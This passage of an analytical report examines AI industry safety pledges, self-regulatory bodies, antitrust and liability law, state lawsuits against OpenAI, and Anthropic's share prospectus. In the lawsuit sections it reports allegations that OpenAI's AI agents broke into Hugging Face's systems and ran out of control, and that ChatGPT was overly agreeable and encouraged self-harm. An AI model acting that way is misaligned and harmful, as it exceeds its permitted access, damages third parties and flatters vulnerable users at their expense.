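He praises OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody forced it to, but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. Some former safety researchers at OpenAI found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI could reply that it has called this a first phase, and that it would be rash to give four organisations full access to its systems within two months. That is a fair reason to start small, but selected access is still not the employee-level access Altman committed to.

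OpenAI said that the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The agreements probably do satisfy the accord, which only requires a company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord thus gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than the one its chief executive had accepted 17 days earlier. Nobody has shown that this was its purpose. But when six rivals and a president have to agree on one document, they are likely to settle on terms that the least willing of them can accept, and the most willing can then fall back on those terms.

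In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also "begun working with embedded evaluators" since September. That is progress, but it doesn't mean the evaluators already have ongoing, employee-like access. He described Anthropic's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, the company can reverse them without breaking a rule.

In the same essay he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and supports, Amodei says any federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas.

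### Whose purposes the accord served

Public alarm is the easiest motive to document. The accord's preamble says that companies should develop their technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, and Huang told reporters that "safety is how trust is earned". A company concerned mainly with its reputation would want a visible promise that requires little new work, and much of the accord fits that description. Frontier developers already monitored their models and had people checking the results. Serious outside audits would require more work, but the accord doesn't specify how serious they have to be.

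The evidence that companies signed to forestall regulation looks strong at first. On the day of the signing, opponents reportedly blocked a Senate bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. Trump opposed new federal rules, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord's rules were modest, and the most prominent developers signed it during a legislative debate.

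Yet the companies hardly needed a pledge to stop a federal law. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the House's own earlier proposals. If a law would cost an industry $100 million but had only a 5 percent chance of passing, a pledge that removed that chance entirely would be worth $5 million. Two signatories were also publicly asking for more legislation. OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, and Amodei wanted binding rules too. Companies that meant only to prevent legislation would not normally ask for it, though both may have been confident that nothing would pass soon.

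The White House had the clearer reason to prefer a pledge, because it needed to respond to a frightening summer and the president didn't want a law. Basu says the accord formalises self-regulation as Washington's answer to the failures. Trump compared the page to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called it "a start", and Zuckerberg also said it wasn't the only thing they would ever do. If another incident leads Congress to reconsider a law, opponents will be able to say that the companies have already acted, while supporters will be able to quote the accord's line about future legislation.

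Staff pressure explains Amodei's essay better than it explains the accord. His plan takes its name from the employees' letter, and its later steps are meant to build what they asked for. The accord has no means of slowing anyone down. It doesn't extend to China either, although the employees, Amodei and Musk had all called for some kind of international arrangement. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down such calls even after progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei did welcome one result of the administration's talks with China, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

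The accord got some reluctant companies to accept outside checks in principle. Meta had refused to sign the European code and xAI had signed only part of it, but both have now promised an outside auditor and a board committee. Their decisions are also consistent with a preference for promises over rules, because the European Commission can fine companies, whereas Trump's accord doesn't provide for fines.

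Outside the industry, Londono (2026) called the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with questions still to answer, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the dangers.

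### A regulator like the one for brokers

The promise to meet about standards could lead to a permanent organisation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The talks began before Amodei's essay and followed a July essay by Hassabis, which proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

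FINRA is a private body funded by its members, but it has far more power than a trade association. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them, and an expelled broker generally can't keep trading with the public. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

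An AI body without a similar law could test models and publish the results, but it couldn't stop a company from leaving, and unlike INPO, it would have no regulator behind it. A company would be most tempted to leave when its test results were bad. The companies could partly make up for this by contract, for example by agreeing to pay a large sum if they release a model that failed the body's tests. Or customers and insurers could insist that models pass.

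The industry already has a weaker organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which four developers founded just after the White House pledge of 2023. Its members compare safety practices and publish technical guidance. With several charities, they set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. This work is useful, but the founders designed the forum for exchanging knowledge, and it doesn't grade its members, as INPO does, or decide whether they may release a model. xAI and Nvidia were not among its first six members, so the forum and the accord cover different companies.

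In September, Musk suggested a more direct arrangement in which rivals would test one another's models before release. He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part. A competitor's engineers are among the people best qualified to find a model's faults, but they also have the most to gain from delaying its release and from studying it early. Someone neutral would therefore still have to settle disputes.

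Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She would add standards of measurement, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what the testers find, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". Of the four, the accord covers the duty to fix problems, in that each company promises its own board that it will fix them.

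### What antitrust law lets rivals agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, almost automatically. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Shared technical standards usually fall into the second group because buyers often gain from them.

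For frontier developers, the risk rises as an agreement moves from knowledge to products:

| What rivals might agree to do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| share a way of blocking weapons advice | low |
| write a common safety test, while each company decides what to do with its result | fairly low, if the process is open and fair |
| show one another unreleased models | higher, because the companies also learn one another's commercial plans |
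| refuse to deal with a developer that fails the test | high, because a court might see a boycott |
| all delay their next models by six months | very high, because the companies would be limiting output together |

A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it stopped its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the law doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to show that their case was different, and their lawyers couldn't promise that they would succeed. This is why an accord about audits was much easier to sign than one about the pace of development.

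Trump's signature doesn't solve the antitrust problem. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices. The companies said federal officials had known about the scheme and approved it, but the Court refused to excuse them because Congress hadn't authorised it. The Justice Department would be unlikely to sue over an agreement that the president had celebrated, but a state, a customer or an excluded rival could, and so could the department under a later president.

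Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it would object. Under a 2004 law, a standards body that notifies the government of its work faces a milder test and lower damages, though the law doesn't protect the companies that take part. Each company can also announce its own policy without agreeing anything with its rivals, as Anthropic did with evaluators. The surest protection is a law like the one that put the SEC in charge of supervising brokers, which has allowed them to cooperate in ways that would otherwise be illegal. If AI companies were to agree on a common pace, the "government support" that Amodei asked for would probably have to take a similar form.

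### Would large companies write the rules against small ones?

A body founded by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might adopt standards that they can afford and newcomers can't. If the required tests and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 20 percent. The founders might do this without intending any harm, because they would naturally write down the procedures they already use, which suit organisations with thousands of employees.

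Companies have used standards bodies against competitors before. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to stop an influential American safety code from approving plastic pipe. They recruited people to join the association that wrote the code, and packed its annual meeting with them to vote against the plastic. They said they were worried about toxic fumes in fires. The Supreme Court ruled against the leading steel producer in 1988, but by then the plastic pipe's maker had lost years of sales.

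The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to frontier developers. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model wouldn't have to test that model again, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can generally afford an audit. California's law already spares smaller developers, using a threshold based partly on revenue. This answers most of the objection, but a well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it has any revenue. A threshold based on sales would miss that start-up, and one based on computing power would burden it. As training gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold would also gradually apply to smaller companies unless someone kept raising it.

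Who votes on the rules therefore matters as much as where the threshold is. FINRA's board reserves seats for small brokers and has more members from outside the industry than from within it, and the SEC can reject a FINRA rule that unnecessarily restricts competition. The talks CNN described involved three of the largest developers and no small ones.

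## Safety promises in court: defence and liability

The White House accord provides no penalty, but a company that breaks a safety promise can still be taken to court. Ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. Their suits show how plaintiffs use a company's public statements about safety, though no court appears to have decided yet whether the allegations are true.

### Florida's case

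Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of releasing a chatbot that encouraged suicides, made teenagers dependent on it and helped people plan killings, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance (harm to a whole community).

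Most of the safety statements Florida relies on come from marketing. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's line "Built with safety in mind", according to Orlando Weekly, and the state's first words are "Not so." The fraud count is based on OpenAI's statements that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is core to its mission.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework plays a smaller part. Florida alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI learned when Google would release a new model, moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before, and squeezed months of testing into a week. Altman is said to have personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The state adds that the framework required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI can answer this last point because it rated GPT-4o as medium risk, and the framework dealt with catastrophes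 such as biological weapons, not suicide. The allegations could still hurt OpenAI in front of a jury, since rushed testing looks careless even if it broke no written rule.

OpenAI first moved the suit from state to federal court, arguing that the state's references to a federal children's privacy law raised federal questions (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

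Florida then asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards while the case continues, citing Altman's own calls for a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes the state's lawyers as saying of the defendants, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But Altman had been calling for limits on the whole industry, and this order would bind only OpenAI. A company can sincerely want industry-wide limits and still oppose an order that lets its competitors carry on.

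OpenAI has set out more of its defence in three private suits over the university shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's arguments that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal misuses factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product. OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow disputes this defence.

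These arguments could defeat Florida's claims about defective design, but they would be weaker against its claims of deception. Consumer law covers advertisements for services as well as products, and the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising. OpenAI's public promises of safety therefore gave the state a claim that doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

### Eight more states and a nonprofit

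On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, misled consumers about its safety and failed to disclose known risks. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would amount to a court-imposed if-then commitment.

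The states rely on OpenAI's general claim that ChatGPT is safe and on its leaders' frank statements about the risks. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. She said that she and her colleagues refused to accept that.

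OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) gives a sense of how far the states agree. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. Meta has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The cases against OpenAI are at an early stage, but the size of that settlement explains why a company would take them seriously.

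In the third case, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the attack on Hugging Face. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and it wants a court order to prevent more hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

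LASST must show that OpenAI acted knowingly, but it doesn't need to show that OpenAI broke a promise, since hacking is illegal whatever a company has said about safety. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a Californian law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, so its test results and incident records may decide the case.

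In its suit of 16 November, California combines the two approaches, objecting to both the agents' hacking and OpenAI's alleged neglect of its own policies.

### What following industry custom proves

A safety standard can also help the company being sued, because following common industry practice is evidence, though not proof, of reasonable care. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radio receivers, even though most tug owners didn't provide radios.

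In March 1928, the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a warning, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owner had roughly followed industry practice, since few owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held it liable. He wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

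Hand later suggested a formula under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose an AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a round of tests would halve that chance. The tests would prevent an expected loss of $5 million. If they cost $2 million, a developer would be negligent to skip them, even if none of its competitors ran them. If they cost $8 million, skipping them would be reasonable. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the real probabilities for a new model, which is one reason courts fall back on custom.

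Industry custom can also count against a developer, because one that skips tests its rivals run has to explain why. A company therefore has a selfish reason to want a race to the top on safety, since persuading competitors to copy its safety policy strengthens its own defence and weakens that of any company that refuses.

A company's own rules carry less weight than the industry's. In 2002 the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial in a case Wal-Mart had lost to a customer who slipped on a puddle, because the trial judge had let the jury treat the company's employee manual as a measure of reasonable care. The Supreme Court reasoned that a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires, and that judges shouldn't discourage this by turning every internal rule into a legal duty. Plaintiffs could still show the jury the manual as evidence.

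The exception is a company that takes on a task other people then depend on. In 2003 Florida's Supreme Court allowed a suit against an electricity company after a truck killed a boy near a broken street light that the company had agreed to maintain. A plaintiff might argue by analogy that a developer that promises to monitor its models for attacks owes a duty to the businesses those models could attack. In its current suit against OpenAI, Florida alleges that the company assumed its duties "voluntarily", but it bases that claim on the company's decision to sell ChatGPT in the state and doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework.

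Frontier safety frameworks offer little defence in most of these suits because they cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while most of the states are suing over suicide, delusions and bad medical advice. A company that wrote its framework mainly to defend itself in court would have started with the harms its users were likely to sue over. The frameworks are more relevant to the Hugging Face cases because OpenAI's policy did cover cyberattacks.

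### Safe harbours

A company that wants more certainty than custom offers may ask legislators for a safe harbour. Texas has one in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. The law bans a short list of abuses, such as developing an AI system intended to encourage self-harm or crime. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or with another recognised framework.

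This defence covers only violations of that one law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce, so it wouldn't stop a family from suing a developer for negligence. A framework that a company wrote for itself probably wouldn't count as "recognised". For data breaches, a 2018 Ohio law goes further by giving a company a defence against private suits if its security programme reasonably conforms to an accepted standard, such as one of NIST's.

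Several proposals would extend this kind of protection to AI developers:

- A Californian bill of 2025, SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in suits over injury or damaged property.
- The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the same year, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, as long as the developers publish specified information about their models.
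- An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophes that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published safety reports.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI's support is unusually direct evidence that a frontier developer wants legal protection in return for publishing a safety standard. But it doesn't show that OpenAI wrote its framework to get that protection, since the framework is more than two years older than the bill.

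Supporters argue that safe harbours give hesitant companies a reason to adopt a standard and record what they do. But a protected company may do no more than the standard requires. If an extra safeguard costs $1 million and would reduce a developer's expected legal claims by $3 million, the developer would gain $2 million by adding it. If a safe harbour already protects the developer from those claims, adding the safeguard would lose it $1 million, and anyone the model injures would bear their own losses.

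Much therefore depends on how strict the standard is. NIST's guidance lists about 200 actions for identifying, measuring and managing risks, but it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, so a developer could follow it conscientiously and still release a dangerous model. A certifying body like the one in SB 813 could set stricter rules, but if companies can choose their certifier, certifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient.

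### How a promise becomes evidence for the other side

A safety promise can hurt a company in three ways. First, a court can treat it as a deceptive statement to consumers. Florida defines deception much as the FTC does. The state can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive. If a court counted 100,000 misled Floridians as 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. Courts don't always count this way, but because they could, an ordinary consumer law may worry a developer more than SB 53, which has a separate rule on false safety statements but limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

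Investors can also sue over misleading statements if they can show that the company knew a statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the investors lost money as a result. Massey Energy, an American coal company, had described itself as a leader in safety and published favourable accident rates. After an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that these statements were false. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

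A company's own warnings can show that it knew of a danger. Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". The state also uses Altman's remarks about human extinction to argue that he knew the product was dangerous and released it anyway.

The White House pledge of 2023 asked developers to publish their models' limitations, but a developer that does so gives future plaintiffs evidence of what it knew. Staying silent is also risky, because Florida is suing OpenAI for, among other things, failing to warn users. The safest warning for a developer is specific and reaches the person at risk. A sentence in a long technical report proves that the company knew of the danger but does little to inform a teenager.

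Under the law of evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use improvements a company makes after an accident to prove that it was negligent before. OpenAI could therefore introduce parental controls in September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his suicide, without admitting that it should have had them earlier.

### Facts and vague praise

Courts excuse vague praise, which they call "puffery", even when it leaves a false impression, because they assume that reasonable people don't rely on it. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders lost a case on these grounds in 2017. The company had promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it, but an appeals court held that such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it. Massey's accident rates weren't puffery, because someone could check them.

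The statements that Florida cites range from one extreme to the other:

| Statement | Could evidence prove it false? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" | hardly, since almost any safety work would make it true |
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | partly, since a court can examine the default settings, but "helps" promises little |
| OpenAI would give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on alignment | yes, once a court decides a fifth of what |
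| a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4 | yes, from the panel's records |

Florida says that Altman made the last of these statements to OpenAI's board in December 2022, and that some of the features had not been approved. It is the most specific of the four, but he didn't make it to consumers, so it can't have misled them about ChatGPT. Florida can use it mainly to attack his credibility.

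Whether OpenAI kept its promise about computing power depends partly on the wording. Florida alleges that the team received only 1 or 2 percent. But when OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured *by then*, spread over four years. If OpenAI had 100 units at the time and has since grown to 1,000, the 20 units it promised would be only 2 percent of its current total, and providing them would still keep the promise. OpenAI's records could show whether the team was ever on course to get its share. Even if it wasn't, few people can have chosen ChatGPT because of this promise. It probably mattered more to researchers deciding where to work.

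In a fraud case, a promise about the future usually counts as false only if the company didn't intend to keep it when making it. A company that sincerely promises to test its models and changes its mind a year later has broken its promise without lying. But if it then leaves the promise on its website, it is misleading people about what it does now.

### One release, two promises

Imagine that a developer hears that a rival is about to launch, and releases its own model without any safety tests. The model then helps someone to injure other people. The developer had published a safety policy, which contained one of two sentences:

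| | "We will test every model before release" | "We aim to test models as appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| **Suit by consumers** | The plaintiff can prove the statement false from the release date and the missing test. The developer can argue that its customers never read it. | The plaintiff must show that the developer had no such aim. The developer can say it judged tests unnecessary. |
| **Suit by investors** | The developer is in serious trouble if it repeated the promise after deciding to skip the tests. | The developer will call the sentence an aspiration, as Hewlett-Packard did. |
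| **Negligence suit by the injured** | The sentence shows that the developer thought testing was feasible and normal. | The sentence shows much the same thing, less clearly. |

The vaguer sentence protects the developer well against the first two suits but poorly against the third. The injured people have to prove that a careful developer would have run the tests, not that anyone lied to them. They can do that with evidence of what other companies do, or with Hand's formula.

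Vague wording isn't a complete defence against claims of deception either. In 2015 the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that tells investors it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Such a statement can mislead, because investors expect the opinion to have some basis. By the same reasoning, "we aim to test models as appropriate" implies that somebody considers what is appropriate. If emails showed that nobody at the developer had discussed testing, the plaintiff would have a much better case.

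If the developer had run the tests, the firm sentence would have served it better. The developer could have shown a judge a clear promise and a record of keeping it, while the vaguer sentence would have added almost nothing to the test results. Firm wording is therefore least risky for a company that expects to keep its word. In the earlier calculation, where breaking a promise meant a loss of 60, the firm promise becomes the better choice once the chance of breaking it falls below about 5 percent.

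### Lawyers' caution or scientific doubt

Published frameworks contain plenty of wording that a defence lawyer could use, including the phrases "may consider" and "as appropriate" that Stelling and colleagues found. Google DeepMind called its first framework exploratory. xAI's draft applied only to models that the company hadn't begun to develop. Nearly every company reserves the right to amend its framework. Many of the firmest duties concern procedures, such as writing a report or holding a review, which a company can prove it carried out even if a disaster follows.

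Legal risk changes what companies do. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that after Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI, some companies began changing their policies and practices to prepare for investigations. These changes could as easily be better safeguards as vaguer promises.

But scientists would choose much of the same wording. Nobody can promise that a test will detect every danger, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. A developer that doesn't know what safeguards it will need in two years has good reason to say "as appropriate" and to keep the right to revise its commitments. When the outcome is uncertain, the most anyone can honestly promise is to follow a procedure. Competition and the need to get many companies to sign the same text can also produce vague wording.

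What a company hedges about can help show whether it is uncertain about the science or worried about lawsuits. Scientific uncertainty explains why a company won't guarantee that a model is harmless, but not why it won't say whether it will run a test, publish the result or hire an outside reviewer, since those are its own decisions. A company worried about lawsuits would hedge about both.

By this test, the vagueness in Anthropic's current policy seems to come largely from scientific uncertainty. The policy is vague about when a model becomes dangerous but fairly definite about how often the company will publish a Risk Report. Scientific uncertainty doesn't explain the roadmap as well, since Anthropic calls even the goals it controls "not hard commitments". Phrases such as "may consider" pausing are ambiguous evidence, because the company controls whether it pauses but can't know in advance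 whether a pause will be necessary. It could still have promised to pause if a test produced a stated result, as some companies once did, so caution about lawsuits or competitors probably played a part.

The White House accord fits neither explanation. Scientists and lawyers would have objected equally to its promise that models won't hack. It also sets no deadline for hiring an auditor, though each company could have hired one within months. The promise about hacking reads more like an attempt to reassure the public after a bad summer, and it gives future plaintiffs a clear statement to quote if another agent breaks into someone's systems.

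Lawsuits might eventually provide better evidence of companies' motives, since plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including earlier drafts of a safety policy. If a company changed "will" to "may" between drafts, the timing could suggest whether it was responding to a disappointing experiment or to a lawsuit. But the most revealing documents may stay secret, because a company can usually refuse to hand over its lawyers' advice.

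## Anthropic's share prospectus: what customers and investors want from a safety standard

Before a company sells shares to the public, it has to publish an account of its business and its risks, and investors can sue if the account leaves out something important. Anthropic filed its account, a registration statement on Form S-1, on 26 October 2026. The sale raised more than $81 billion, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic wrote the filing for people who mainly wanted to know how the company would make money, so it helps to show where Anthropic expected safety to earn or cost it money.

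### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Prospective investors can therefore see from the cover that Anthropic may give up some profit.

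Anthropic is less open about how much it might give up for safety. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company plays down both AI's dangers and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tries to sound as normal as it can. He says the core of the business plan is to build AI that builds better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

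A week later Anthropic added a warning about that plan. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting this threshold triggers Anthropic's conditional promises to delay. The old policy had discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, but securities law encourages it to do so, because investors could sue if the company didn't disclose something that might delay its products.

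The same amendment shows why a long delay would strain Anthropic's finances. The company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly over two decades, that is about $45 billion a year. During a pause in training, Anthropic could still use the computers to run its existing models for customers. But if rivals kept improving their models, it might lose customers while still owing the same amount.

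The prospectus's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Length isn't a good measure of candour, since a company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue when it happens. Still, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which few companies do. It also admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

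Anthropic's prospectus also warns that the company's public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Florida is using OpenAI's statements this way. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, quotes the warning in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He objects that Anthropic describes harms to the public only as possible costs to itself, and proposes that it file a second document about harms to everyone else. The omission is normal because a prospectus exists to protect investors, but it means the public can't learn from even a very thorough prospectus how much danger it faces.

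Anthropic also lists its views on regulation as a commercial risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company fears investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions, but still expects to continue its political advocacy. A company that took up safety only to please the authorities would have changed its position by the time of the filing, although Anthropic may also expect a later administration to be friendlier.

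### Whose safety the customer is buying

Anthropic has long presented safety as good for business. Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and what corporate customers wanted, because "businesses value trust and reliability". In a sales sheet, Anthropic describes its safety research as a way to keep AI reliable and useful for companies as the technology becomes more capable.

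Reliability and data protection benefit the buyer. A bank loses money if a model invents a figure in a loan report or leaks a client's records. Catastrophic risk falls mostly on other people, and the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm if someone used the same model to make a biological weapon.

Suppose one safeguard adds 10 to the price of a contract and saves the bank 12 in errors. The bank will pay for it. A second safeguard also adds 10, but saves the bank 1 and everyone else 500. It does far more good than the first, but the bank won't pay for it unless its managers are unusually public-spirited.

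Some research serves both purposes. A model that reliably follows its instructions is less likely to delete a customer's database or sabotage its developer's work. But other safeguards annoy customers, as when a filter against weapons advice blocks an ordinary question about medicine. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic advertised in September 2026 that its safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biological questions, and that cybersecurity interventions would fall by roughly 60 percent per session for some users. At the time, OpenAI was warning that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work.

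Anthropic may have reduced the interventions by making its filters more accurate, in which case nobody lost protection. Either way, it expected customers to welcome fewer interruptions, and said so shortly before asking investors for money.

### When a standard tells the buyer something

A buyer usually can't inspect a developer's safety work, but can learn something about it if the developer meets a standard that careless companies would find too expensive. Economists call this signalling. Michael Spence described it in 1973 using the example of job applicants, whose abilities employers can't observe directly but can infer from their degrees.

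Suppose that a contract is worth 25 to the company that wins it, and that the buyer insists on a safety standard. Meeting the standard costs a careful company 10, because it already does most of the work, and a careless one 40. Only the careful company will bother. If both can instead comply on paper for 5, both will:

| | Careful company gains | Careless company gains | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
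| Standard that requires real work | 25 − 10 = 15 | 25 − 40 = −15 | which company is careful |
| Standard that requires paperwork | 25 − 5 = 20 | 25 − 5 = 20 | nothing |

Inspections can fix the second standard. Suppose a company caught complying only on paper loses 60 in cancelled business. If the chance of getting caught is q, the careless company expects to gain 20 − 60q, which is negative once q exceeds a third. Inspectors can therefore miss more than half of offenders and still make cheating unprofitable.

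Growth in sales has the opposite effect. A careless company that spends 40 to meet the first standard loses 15 if the certificate wins it one contract, but gains 10 if it wins two. The buyer may not mind, as long as meeting the standard makes the product safe. But the buyer can no longer tell from the certificate how the company behaves where the standard has no rules.

This matters for frontier developers because they sell so much. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. An audit costs very little compared with that revenue. A safeguard that makes every sale a little harder, or a rule that excludes some customers altogether, is much better evidence than an audit that a developer cares about safety.

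### Certificates, surveys and insurance

The main international certificate for AI management is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. A company that wants the certificate must adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct faults. An accredited auditor then examines these arrangements. The certificate lasts three years, with a check every year.

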